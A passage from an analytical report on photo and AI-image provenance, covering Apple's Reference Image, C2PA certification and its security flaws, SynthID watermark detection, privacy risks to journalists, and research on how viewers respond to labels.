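Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). An AI model also tests whether the raw data looks like the output of a real Apple sensor. Apple keeps this model secret so that attackers cannot practise against it. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible, but it means that a system built on exact signatures depends partly on a statistical judgement that outsiders cannot check.

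Gregory's main technical question is about photographs of screens. A forger could display an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photograph it in Reference mode. The signature would be correct, because the sensor did capture those pixels. Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for this well-known attack. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem online and also objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The attack is more worrying because, as EBU observes, photographing a screen can also defeat SynthID. In principle, one photograph could both remove the watermark that identifies an image as AI-made and add proof that a camera took it.

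Reference Image will also take time to spread. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that people need new hardware and have to choose the mode for each picture that matters. He still called it significant that such a large company is working on the problem (*Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026). Apple (2026) said in its launch announcement that people could not take reference images in China or the EU at first, though those in the EU could view and develop them.

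Apple controls more of the path from camera to viewer than any other camera maker. Its phone signs the picture, its servers check it, and its Photos app shows the result. Two iPhone owners can therefore benefit without waiting for anyone else, an advantage that C2PA cameras lack. The usual obstacles still apply once the picture goes to a newspaper or a social network. Apple offers software that lets other apps display reference images, but their developers have to use it, and a platform that resizes the file would presumably break the signature.

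### Do several schemes split the network?

PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, written before the launch, warned that Apple's system could be separate from C2PA, the standard that Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google already use. A newsroom that has set up C2PA checks would then need a second process for iPhone pictures. The ADM+S Centre's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* made a similar complaint in 2025, that each watermark works only with its own detector.

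Having several competing schemes mainly burdens whoever checks the images. Suppose a platform finds it worthwhile to support a scheme only if at least 20% of uploaded AI images use it. The platform would support a single scheme used by 60% of the images, but if that 60% were divided evenly among five schemes, each would cover only 12% and the platform would support none. Makers would label just as many images as before, but the share the platform could check would fall from 60% to zero.

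Competing telephone networks are worse in one respect, because a caller needs a separate line for each, whereas a picture can carry several signals at once. OpenAI already adds two. Makers can therefore reduce the damage from competing schemes fairly easily by using several, as IPTC suggests, unless a rival doesn't let others use its watermark.

It also matters whether the schemes do the same job. SynthID and Content Seal both indicate that an AI tool made or edited an image, so if Meta switched to SynthID, viewers would lose little and have one fewer detector to try. Content Credentials and Reference Image overlap less. Busschots (2026), in *Apple Reference Image -v- C2PA*, came to see that they solve different problems, after first assuming that Apple had needlessly reinvented an existing standard. Content Credentials record a picture's history, including each edit and the organisation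 behind it. A reference image shows what the sensor captured but doesn't record who took it or what happened to the edited version. A news agency that wants credit for its work needs Content Credentials, while an anonymous witness may be safer with a reference image.

If Apple had planned to add Content Credentials to the iPhone and chose Reference Image instead, C2PA lost a very large potential adopter. If Apple would otherwise have done nothing, the new system adds signed photographs that would not have existed. No public evidence shows which is true. Apple's decision would fit Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large networks tend to avoid compatibility, but the company has given serious technical reasons for it.

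Apple also announced that a software update later in 2026 would add Google's SynthID watermark to most images edited with Apple's AI tools. If it follows through, iPhones will use SynthID for AI edits and Apple's own signature for untouched photographs. To recognise both, along with pictures from a Pixel, a Leica and Meta's image generator, a social platform would need to support at least four schemes.

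## Making media signing cheap without making it worthless

Let's Encrypt gives a website a free certificate after a short automatic test. Makers of cameras and image editors can now get free certificates for signing media, but C2PA has to approve the product first. This approval takes more effort than getting the certificate, but without it the signature would mean little.

### Getting a signature that checkers accept

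Anyone can build C2PA's format into a product without joining the coalition or paying a licence fee, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. But checking programs look for a CA on C2PA's trust list, and those CAs issue certificates only for approved products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the process:

1. **Application.** The maker signs a legal agreement with C2PA and documents the product's security. It has to explain how the product generates and stores signing keys, which other systems it relies on, and what protects it from misuse and attack.
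2. **Review.** C2PA's staff examine the documents, resolve any questions and set the highest assurance level that the product can have. There are two levels. A higher level means more confidence that the product signs only what it should.
3. **Listing.** C2PA adds the product to a public list.
4. **Certificate.** The maker applies to a CA on the trust list. The CA may also ask for evidence from the individual device, such as a statement about its software signed by a security chip.

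The certificate includes an assurance level, which can be lower than the product's maximum. For example, a camera app approved for level 2 might get only a level 1 certificate on an old phone without a suitable chip. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

Early adopters have to go through this process too. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026. Makers on that list can keep signing until their certificates expire. Their older pictures will still pass, but C2PA expects checking programs to show that those pictures were signed under an earlier trust model.

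Each certificate authority sets its own prices. SSL.com, for example, gives approved products a free level 1 certificate for a year, with up to 10,000 trusted timestamps. A timestamp is a signed statement of when the signature existed, and it keeps a picture verifiable after the certificate expires. SSL.com's chief executive, Grove, says in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that some security standards stalled for years because only the biggest companies could afford to start.

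SSL.com's offer is the closest thing to a Let's Encrypt for media, but it is much more limited. If an app signed all its users' pictures with one certificate, 500 people each signing ten pictures a day would use up the timestamps in two days. SSL.com also reserves automation for paying customers, and automatic renewal was a large part of what made Let's Encrypt useful.

Free certificates also solve a smaller problem for media signing than they did for the web. Hundreds of millions of websites each needed a certificate, but one approval can cover every phone of a given model. For Google or Nikon, the price of certificates is probably minor compared with the cost of designing secure hardware. The price matters more to a small team building a camera app, which also has to prepare the security documents before it can get a free certificate.

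### What a certificate authority can test

A Let's Encrypt certificate claims only that the applicant controls the domain, and an automatic test checks nearly all of that claim. Someone looking at a signed photograph wants to know much more, above all whether a camera really captured the scene.

A CA can't test this over the internet. It can automatically check evidence from a security chip that the device is running approved software, but it must still trust that the maker built the chip properly, wrote software without serious flaws and described both honestly. A flaw in a camera's software may also let people sign fakes with every camera of that model, whereas a stolen website key lets an attacker impersonate only that site.

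Offline cameras are an especially difficult case. C2PA lets them sign with stored keys, since a photographer in a war zone may have no connection for weeks. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results. They recommend secure enclaves, isolated parts of the hardware that protect signing even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device. Enclaves make signatures more credible, but they add to the cost of each camera and cannot be fitted to most old ones.

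A low price does not weaken a signature if the review behind it is strict. Cutting back the review is more worrying. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, says that applicants in the first phase would declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) says that the result is still mostly a review of what makers report about themselves, and that C2PA does not examine a product's source code or test how it works. C2PA describes its requirements as stringent and says that it vets the products. Both descriptions could be accurate, since staff can read a maker's application carefully and still miss a fault that the maker did not know about.

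Two assurance levels could let cheap signing and strict signing coexist. A hobby app could use level 1, and a news agency could insist on level 2. This works only if someone checks the level. Web users hardly noticed the stricter certificates that displayed a company's name, so it would be safer for a newsroom's software to check the level and apply the agency's rule automatically.

### Nikon's recall

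Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's online service and loaded it onto the camera. Soon afterwards, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that he could make the camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, suspended the service and then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

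Horshack faked credentials without breaking any cryptography, although C2PA's own FAQ says that faking them "would require breaking current cryptographic standards". The camera signed a picture that it should have rejected, and the signature was mathematically correct.

Revoking the certificates did not solve the problem either, because checking programs have to detect the revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that the programs would have to change, and heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the forged images. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of Horshack's certificate to November 2025. When they tested one of the forged images more than six months later, Adobe's tool reported a valid signature, while another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported an invalid one. Neither tool reported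 that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask the certificate authority (CA) about a particular certificate, which can give the CA information about what someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues consider it better for privacy to download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally, but C2PA forbids this.

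C2PA lets the signer obtain proof that the certificate is still valid and attach it when signing, so the viewer doesn't have to contact the CA. However, the proof doesn't cover problems discovered later. Nikon's certificates would have counted as valid on the day Horshack used one.

The web compensates for unreliable revocation by making certificates expire sooner, which is harder to do for photographs. A website needs a valid certificate only while someone is visiting and can replace a bad one the same day, but a photograph may have to remain verifiable for decades, and the photographer cannot take it again with a better certificate. With short-lived certificates, cameras would also have to go online more often to renew them, and each picture would need a reliable timestamp to remain valid after its certificate expired.

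Timestamps can also limit the damage of a recall. If a thief stole a key in June, a CA could reject only the signatures made since then and still accept earlier ones. Nikon probably could not have done this, because the fault seems to have been there from the first day. Honest photographers who had used the new feature therefore also lost the support of Nikon's signature.

### The 2026 security analysis

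Golaszewski and colleagues examined the C2PA specification, several checking tools and the approval programme. They also built a formal model of how signers, timestamp services and checkers exchange data, and used it to look for cases where the signer and checker could end up with conflicting information. In one case, the two had different times for the signature.

The table gives their main criticisms.

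| Weakness | Possible result | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The signed data do not refer to the trusted timestamp | Someone replaces the timestamp, and a genuine picture shows the wrong date | Tie the time securely to the content |
| Tools do not have to check for revoked certificates | A tool accepts a forgery made with a compromised key | Require the check, using a method that protects privacy |
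| The signer can leave parts of the file unprotected | Someone changes the location without breaking the signature | Protect the whole file |
| Approved tools follow different rules | One tool accepts a picture that another rejects | Require consistent results |
| C2PA approves products without a technical examination | An approved product may not follow the specification | Require independent security audits |

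The unprotected parts let a photographer, for example, remove the location from a picture later without invalidating the signature. But when the researchers changed the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, an approved checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the highest assurance level, but a high level is only evidence that the device protects its signing process, not that it protects every detail stored with the picture. The researchers suggest using additional signatures for deletions instead of leaving parts unprotected.

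Some signed pictures have stopped being verifiable. Arizona's Secretary of State signed an image in a pilot project, and it passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA says that credentials can remain valid indefinitely, even after the certificate expires, but the Arizona case suggests that users cannot count on this in every implementation.

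Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA does not meet any of its security goals, and advise against relying on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The first conclusion sounds broader than the practical danger, because only an attacker who has a compromised key can exploit the revocation problem that they say defeats every goal. Their advice about high-stakes uses is easier to accept, because a court or newspaper has to expect determined forgers and may need to establish exactly when and where someone took a picture.

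Early in 2026, C2PA announced changes in version 2.3 to how programs validate data and detect tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues say that this version and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their proposals, but that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The revocation check is still optional.

Stricter checks would make signing and verification more expensive. Independent audits could be particularly hard on the small developers that free certificates are supposed to help. One compromise would be to require audits only for level 2 and to fund audits of widely used open-source software that many small products could share.

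### Risks to journalists and witnesses

A signature can also expose the person who made the picture. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, examines how this could happen. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), the report sets out seven scenarios, and about thirty experts reviewed it.

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Techdirt, 2026) presents a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She entered her name and email address when she installed it, and by default the software adds her account details to every file she exports. The setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group,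 but the file contains her name.

C2PA says its core specification does not support naming people, in order to protect privacy. The filmmaker's name comes from a separate identity extension. This distinction is correct but would not help her, because she sees one program with one export button. Some photographers want the extension to get credit for their work, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how such users want to connect credentials to their identities. Software makers could serve both groups by leaving names out unless the user adds them.

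Even without a name, a photographer's pictures may include times, locations and device identifiers. Each detail may be harmless alone, but someone who collects months of them could work out where the photographer goes. Taddist warns in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* that a newsroom can expose its field reporters in this way and put them in physical danger. Viewers face a risk too, because a service that checks a picture may record who requested the check.

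WITNESS also worries that a government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing signed pictures, which it could do without changing the specification. WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who does not understand the system. Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, goes further and predicts that identity requirements are close to inevitable once watermarks are compulsory. A law can require an AI label without requiring anyone's name, but the identity extension does make it easier to introduce a law that requires both.

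WITNESS supports provenance technology and wants safeguards built in before the technology spreads. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers technical safeguards, from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to show that a picture comes from a news agency without revealing who took it. The agency also doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, because a government could then force it to.

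This anonymity makes abuse harder to deal with. If one of the agency's 200 photographers signs a fake and nobody can tell who did it, the agency may have to either leave that person's access in place or replace everyone's credentials. Apple's Reference Image avoids part of this problem because Apple can revoke a single sensor, but its users have to rely on Apple's servers.

Staying anonymous may also cost money. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* considers the possibility that buyers will pay more for pictures with credentials, which would put people who avoid the tools for privacy reasons at a disadvantage. The makers who choose the default settings bear neither this cost nor the physical danger, so they have less reason to consider them.

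### Watermarks and their detectors

Watermarks need no certificates, and an AI developer can add one to its own model without anyone's permission. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that the French developer Mistral began adding watermarks to text and images in December 2026, together with signed C2PA data where the file format allows it. Its Vibe app marks content by default, including content from other companies' models that Mistral hosts, but marking is off by default for business customers who use Mistral's models through its Studio or programming interface. Presumably Mistral's costs are low in both cases, but business customers may not want the mark.

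Checking is harder to make public, because a public watermark detector, unlike a C2PA checker, helps attackers. In early 2025, Fairoze and colleagues wrote that only trusted users could add or detect any known industry watermark.

Several developers now offer a compromise, a public page where people can upload a file to have it checked. Mistral has one, along with an interface for automated checks, and says it does not keep the files. The developer keeps the detector on its own servers, so it can limit how many checks each person makes. But users have to send the developer their files and trust its answer, and they cannot check anything if the service closes. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that most people cannot access the detectors at all.

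Social platforms need to check far more files than a person does. Suppose that a platform receives 10 million genuine photographs a day and runs four developers' detectors on each. If each detector wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%

That is about 40,000 genuine photographs a day. The developers could set stricter thresholds, but their detectors would then miss more marked images. The developers would also have to let a competitor make 40 million checks a day, which is hard to do while tightly limiting use of the detectors.

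Young and colleagues recommend that developers add protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. With two watermarks, for example, the public could check one while investigators kept the detector for the other private. An attacker who removed the public watermark would not know whether the other had survived, but most viewers would still depend on the public one.

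A better solution would be a watermark that anyone can check but only the owner can add. Fairoze and colleagues proved that such a watermark is possible in theory. Their simplest version hides a digital signature in the last binary digit of each colour value, which changes the value by at most one step out of 256. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but ordinary compression may destroy it.

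The sturdier version uses an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what an image looks like and changes little when someone crops or compresses the image. The owner signs the embedding and hides it and the signature in the image with a robust watermark. A checker extracts them, verifies the signature, calculates a new embedding from the image and tests whether the two embeddings are close enough.

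This depends on different pictures having different embeddings. Fairoze and colleagues found that attackers could get the best embedding models of the time to produce similar embeddings for unrelated images, so a valid signature from one picture could appear to belong to another. Better models tended to resist this somewhat more, which gives some hope for the approach. Space is another problem, because a common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, nearly four times what the partner version of SynthID can hold, and the embedding needs room too.

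Even a working version of this watermark would solve only part of the problem. Fairoze and colleagues designed it to survive everyday edits and prevent forgery, not to withstand deliberate removal. An attacker could keep editing an image and checking it with the public detector until the watermark was gone.

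## Deciding what viewers are shown, and when a missing credential means something

A browser could check pictures much as it checks websites. It could look for Content Credentials or a watermark as the page loads, show what it finds, and warn about pictures that have neither. In 2026 Google added checks for AI-made pictures to Chrome and its search engine, but they run only when a user asks.

### Checks on request

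Google announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, published on 19 May 2026, that SynthID checks, already available in its AI assistant Gemini, would reach Search that day and Chrome within weeks. Checks for Content Credentials started in Gemini the same day and were due in Search and Chrome within months. To use these checks, someone selects a picture with a search tool such as Lens or Circle to Search, or opens Gemini in Chrome, and asks whether AI made the picture.

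By October, Search, Gemini and Chrome were together handling more than one million requests for watermark checks a day, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether Search and Chrome can also read Content Credentials yet. On the watermark's product page, *Google SynthID*, Google DeepMind still tells users to upload a file and ask.

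Google has added two other ways to check since May. Its Messages app for Android had begun reading Content Credentials by September, and its SynthID Detector website, previously limited to testers such as journalists and researchers, opened to everyone in October. The website recognises SynthID marks from four companies, while Gemini and OpenAI's page each still recognise only their own company's marks (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

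| Where | What it looks for | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | SynthID from Google's tools; Content Credentials | Upload the file and ask |
| Search and Chrome | SynthID | Select or upload the file and ask |
| SynthID Detector website | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and upload the file |
| Google Messages on Android | Content Credentials | Press and hold the message, tap "Info" and scroll down |

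None of these tools shows a result unprompted, so they help only people who are already suspicious, and a good fake doesn't make people suspicious. In Messages, a file without credentials has no "How this was made" section, as Sood (2026) explains in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*. Since August, Gemini users have been able to turn off the visible mark on pictures they generate, although the hidden SynthID and C2PA marks stay in the file, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. A viewer who doesn't run a check may therefore see no sign of AI.

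The answer a user sees can also be less reliable than the check behind it. When Google launched image checks in Gemini, it said the assistant would look for the watermark and also use "its own reasoning". One reply may therefore combine a reliable detection with a guess based on the picture's appearance. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from weaker ones. They also want research into tools that show provenance where people see the content.

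Social platforms show some labels automatically. Google announced in May that Instagram would start labelling photos and videos signed by the camera, beginning with those from Pixel phones. Viewers can learn something about a Pixel photo from its label, but they can infer very little from a missing label on another photo, because most phones do not sign their pictures.

### What Google's totals measure

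In May, Google reported that it had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos and that people had used the check in Gemini 50 million times. Google had been adding watermarks since 2023, before the check was available. Its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the number of marked items at over 20 billion when the checks began. Google therefore marked about 80 billion more items while people made those 50 million checks, or about 1,600 items for each check.

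By October, Google's total had grown to more than 180 billion, an increase of about 80 billion in 141 days, or roughly 570 million a day. With one million requests a day, there was about one check for every 570 newly marked items. Checking seems to have grown faster than marking, although the October figure includes Search and Chrome and the May figure does not.

Even if each of those million daily requests were about a different, newly marked picture, they would cover less than 0.2% of newly marked pictures. This is good evidence that checks on request cannot match a system that marks every file automatically. It does not show what share of the pictures people see gets checked, because many generated images never leave their maker's computer and a single check by a journalist may inform millions of readers. People also check pictures that have no watermark, and Google has not said how often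 a check finds one.

The ratio therefore can't replace the "checked" step in end-to-end coverage. A better measure would be the share of image views in which the viewer saw a result. Google publishes a comparable figure for HTTPS, the share of page loads that use it.

### Warning about every unmarked picture

Suppose that Chrome did for pictures what it now does for insecure sites, and warned about every one without a credential showing its origin. Assume that 10% of the images people see are deceptive and that none of these has a credential. Let c be the share of honest images that do have one. The chance that an unmarked image is deceptive is then

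0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − c))

The denominator is the share of all images that trigger the warning, which simplifies to 1 − 0.9c. The table shows the results for 1,000 images, 100 of them deceptive.

| Honest images with a credential (c) | Images with a warning | Honest images among them | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 50% | 550 | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 190 | 90 | 53% |
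| 99% | 109 | 9 | 92% |

If half of honest images were signed (c = 50%), the warning would appear on more than half of all images and be wrong more than four times out of five. It is right more often than wrong only when c exceeds 89%. Most of the improvement comes when c is already high: raising c from 0% to 50% improves the warning's accuracy by 8 percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 99% improves it by 39. On news sites, where IPTC found manifests on 0.22% of images, the warning would appear on practically every picture and give readers no useful information.

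Chrome labelled all insecure pages once they had fallen to between 15% and 24% of page loads on the main platforms. For warnings on images to be equally rare, c would have to be between 84% and 94%. Even then, an image warning would be harder to justify. "Not secure" was true of every page that Chrome labelled, whether or not anyone was attacking it, and the site's owner could remove the label with a free certificate. "No credentials" would also be true, but many people would probably read it as "fake", and the person who took the picture often could do nothing about it.

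The 10% is also an assumption, and probably too high for family photos or pictures of sofas for sale. If only 1% of images were deceptive, a warning would be right 9% of the time at c = 90% and 50% of the time at c = 99%. When deception is rarer, credentials have to be closer to universal before a missing one means much.

Some deceptive images would also carry valid credentials. Once unmarked pictures looked suspicious, forgers would have more reason to stage a scene for a signing camera or use one to photograph a fake image on a screen. If a fifth of the deceptive images had valid credentials, 20 of the 1,000 would escape the warning, and people might trust them more than they would today.

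### Honest pictures without credentials

Several kinds of genuine pictures will lack credentials for a long time, even if every new camera signs. The first is old photographs. C2PA lets signers add provenance later, so an archive can sign a picture from 1995 today, but the signature then confirms what the archive says about the picture, not the moment of capture. A newspaper might do this for its whole collection, but a family with a box of prints won't.

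Taking a screenshot also loses the original's manifest, and people take screenshots for ordinary reasons, such as to share a message, a map or a funny post. A phone could sign the screenshot, but the signature would prove only what was on the screen.

Some people also leave credentials off deliberately. A witness who films soldiers may fear that the metadata will identify the phone, and a warning on the film would discredit someone who needs to be believed. People who have older phones and can't afford a new one would get the same warning. Young and colleagues note this danger and recommend public education and more research on how provenance is displayed, so that viewers do not dismiss authentic media because it lacks provenance information.

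These exceptions add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the honest pictures in circulation are older than signing cameras, that 10% of the rest are screenshots or other copies without a manifest, and that the makers of 5% of the remainder turned credentials off. Then c cannot exceed

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 68%

At that level, a warning would appear on 38% of all images and be right about 26% of the time, even if every camera maker had adopted the standard and every platform preserved the data. A general warning about unmarked pictures is therefore unlikely to make sense in the foreseeable future.

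### When the AI mark is missing

Honest photographers have a reason to keep a credential showing that a camera took the picture, but someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph has a motive to remove the mark identifying it as AI-made. Wider adoption therefore affects the camera credential and the AI mark differently.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, AI tools made 300, including all 100 deceptive ones. Suppose every AI developer adds a mark, and deceivers remove it while the 200 honest AI images keep it. Of the 800 unmarked images, 12.5% are then deceptive, compared with 10% of all images, because the only images excluded from the unmarked group are harmless. If half of the deceivers carelessly leave the mark in place, the deceptive share of unmarked images falls to 6.7%. A missing mark can therefore be slightly reassuring, but it never proves that an image is authentic.

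Google's own detector comes with the same caution on its website: "This is not a general AI detector" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Young and colleagues cite researchers who deliberately removed hidden watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and they expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat every current method.

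Finding a mark is much more informative than finding none. Rijo notes that Gowal and colleagues still detected the partner version of SynthID in 99.72% of marked images under the worst edits they tried, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But the mark shows only that someone used an AI tool, not that they wanted to deceive anyone.

A deceiver can even exploit the mark, in what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, an official could use an AI tool to brighten the sky in a genuine photograph of police violence, then circulate the marked version as proof that the picture is fake. Google's detector would correctly report that the file "was made or edited with Google AI". To counter this, Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

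### How people read the labels

All this assumes that viewers understand what they are shown. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), including Adobe's Andy Parsons, tested an early version of provenance labels in *Examining the impact of provenance-enabled media on trust and accuracy perceptions*. They showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures. Participants tended to confuse the reliability of the provenance record with the truth of the content.

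More recent experiments have mostly tested AI labels. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues showed some people an AI-generated image with a label and others the same image without one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Effect of a label on | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
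|---|---|---|
| Belief in the post's main claim | −0.21 (−0.29 to −0.12) | −0.25 (−0.33 to −0.17) |
| Credibility of the image | Not measured | −0.34 (−0.42 to −0.26) |
| Willingness to share | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.03) |
| Willingness to "like" | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.08) | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.001) |
| Willingness to comment or reply | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.02) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.06) |

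These effects are real but modest. A drop of 0.25 means the average person who saw the label believed the claim roughly as much as someone at the 40th percentile of those who didn't see it. Many people evidently still believed the post. The effects on sharing were even smaller, and they are based on what people said they would do.

The experiments also could not show whether labels harm honest posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on images, points out that Wittenberg and colleagues used only images that were both AI-generated and misleading, so any loss of belief counted as a success. On a real platform, the same label would also appear on a charity's AI illustration of a true story.

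Results for text are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists some experiments in which labels lowered perceived accuracy or quality and others in which they had no significant effect. It suggests that one reason for the difference may be the use of volunteers from online panels. Its own experiment used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better, and labelled an article as AI-generated for half of them. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had little other effect.

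*From AI labels to trust* (2026) found that labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change people's trust in them or their intention to share them. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a systematic review, found ten studies of AI disclosure in news, few of which isolated the effect of the label. One of the ten, especially relevant to Content Credentials, tested labels reading "Verified", "AI-generated" and "Edited", with details that people could click on, and found that they had no effect on trust compared with no labels.

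That is a weak result for a badge of approval, and it agrees with the research on padlocks. Viewers who notice a badge may also read too much into it, as Feng and colleagues' participants did. According to the 2026 review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, wording, placement and the treatment of missing credentials all influence how people interpret a provenance label.

### Added trust in unlabelled pictures

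When a platform attaches warnings to only some posts, people find the rest more credible. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. People evidently judge a label in relation to the items around it, so a study that shows each person one labelled picture may not predict how people respond to a feed in which only some AI images have labels.

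A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a label lowers belief in a deceptive image by 0.25 standard deviations, as in Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, and that platforms label 46% of deceptive images, the average for AI images in Indicator's March audit. Labelling then reduces belief in deceptive images overall unless the unlabelled 54% gain more than

0.25 × 46 / 54 ≈ 0.21

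An increase that large seems unlikely. But Indicator did not try to remove the marks from its test images, and people who want to deceive often will. If platforms labelled only 10% of deceptive images, an increase of 0.03 in the other 90% would cancel the benefit. The studies discussed here do not measure the implied truth effect for AI-generated images in a realistic feed. It would be worth measuring before platforms label many more harmless AI images while missing the dangerous ones.

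A platform could reduce the risk by noting on unlabelled pictures that it doesn't know their origin. But this would put a note on most pictures, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Showing the note only when someone asks about a picture avoids this problem, though people who don't ask won't see it.

### Newsrooms, insurers and courts

A missing credential is more informative if the person checking knows that the source normally signs its content. A viewer rarely knows this about a picture on social media, but an organisation that controls how its pictures are taken can set the signing policy itself.

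Suppose an insurer asks customers to photograph damage with its own app, which signs each picture. Of 10,000 customers who make claims, 200 send deceptive pictures from elsewhere, and 98% of the honest customers manage to use the app. Then 396 claims arrive without a credential, and about half of them, 200, are deceptive. The insurer can send an inspector to all 396. If only half of the honest customers used the app, 5,100 claims would lack a credential and only about 4% of those would be deceptive, so most inspections would be wasted.

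The insurer should not approve signed claims without further checks, because a fraudster can use the app to photograph someone else's dented car. It also shouldn't reject a claim just because the credential is missing, since that group includes 196 honest customers. The insurer can make a phone call inexpensively, whereas a browser has nobody to call about an unmarked picture.

Companies can also check for AI marks. In May, Google launched a paid detection service for businesses, and Tarre lists insurance fraud and fact-checking among its intended uses. The service can detect content from Google's models and other popular ones, and it may catch careless fraudsters. But a clean result is little evidence that content is genuine, so an insurer still benefits from the signing app, which provides evidence of where the content came from.

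A news agency is in a similar position with its own photographers. It can issue cameras that sign every picture and make sure its editing software keeps the manifests. If a staff picture arrives without one, the editor has good reason to ask why. Applying the same test to eyewitness pictures would be useless because very few of them have credentials, so the agency needs to treat the two groups separately. It may also want more information than the public sees. Young and colleagues suggest giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that would confuse ordinary viewers, because an expert can weigh them against other evidence.

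Deciding what a missing credential means is harder in court. If a police force's body cameras sign every recording, a missing signature is a reason to demand an explanation, but a missing signature on a bystander's video means nothing. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence or journalism. Their advice is a strong reason against accepting a picture because it has a valid credential, but a weaker reason against asking questions when an expected credential is missing, since the court or editor still decides on the other evidence.

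Any of these organisations could test its system before relying on it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes following a single file from its creation to a disputed decision. The testers keep a true record of every edit, send the file through a realistic workflow, and give each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have. They then measure both whether the signal survived and whether the reviewers made better decisions. A newsroom may not have the means to run a test that needs a developer's private model or thousands of paid queries.

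## Requiring adoption: platform entry rules and law

Gmail and Yahoo got bulk senders to authenticate their mail by making delivery depend on it. A social platform could likewise refuse pictures and videos that carry no provenance data. So far the big platforms have asked for much less, and most mandates have come from governments.

### Why platforms accept unmarked media

Spam uses up a mailbox provider's storage and staff time, and users who get too much of it complain or leave. An unmarked AI video costs a platform no more than any other video, and if people watch it, the platform can sell advertising beside it. The harm falls on viewers who believe the video or on the person it imitates.

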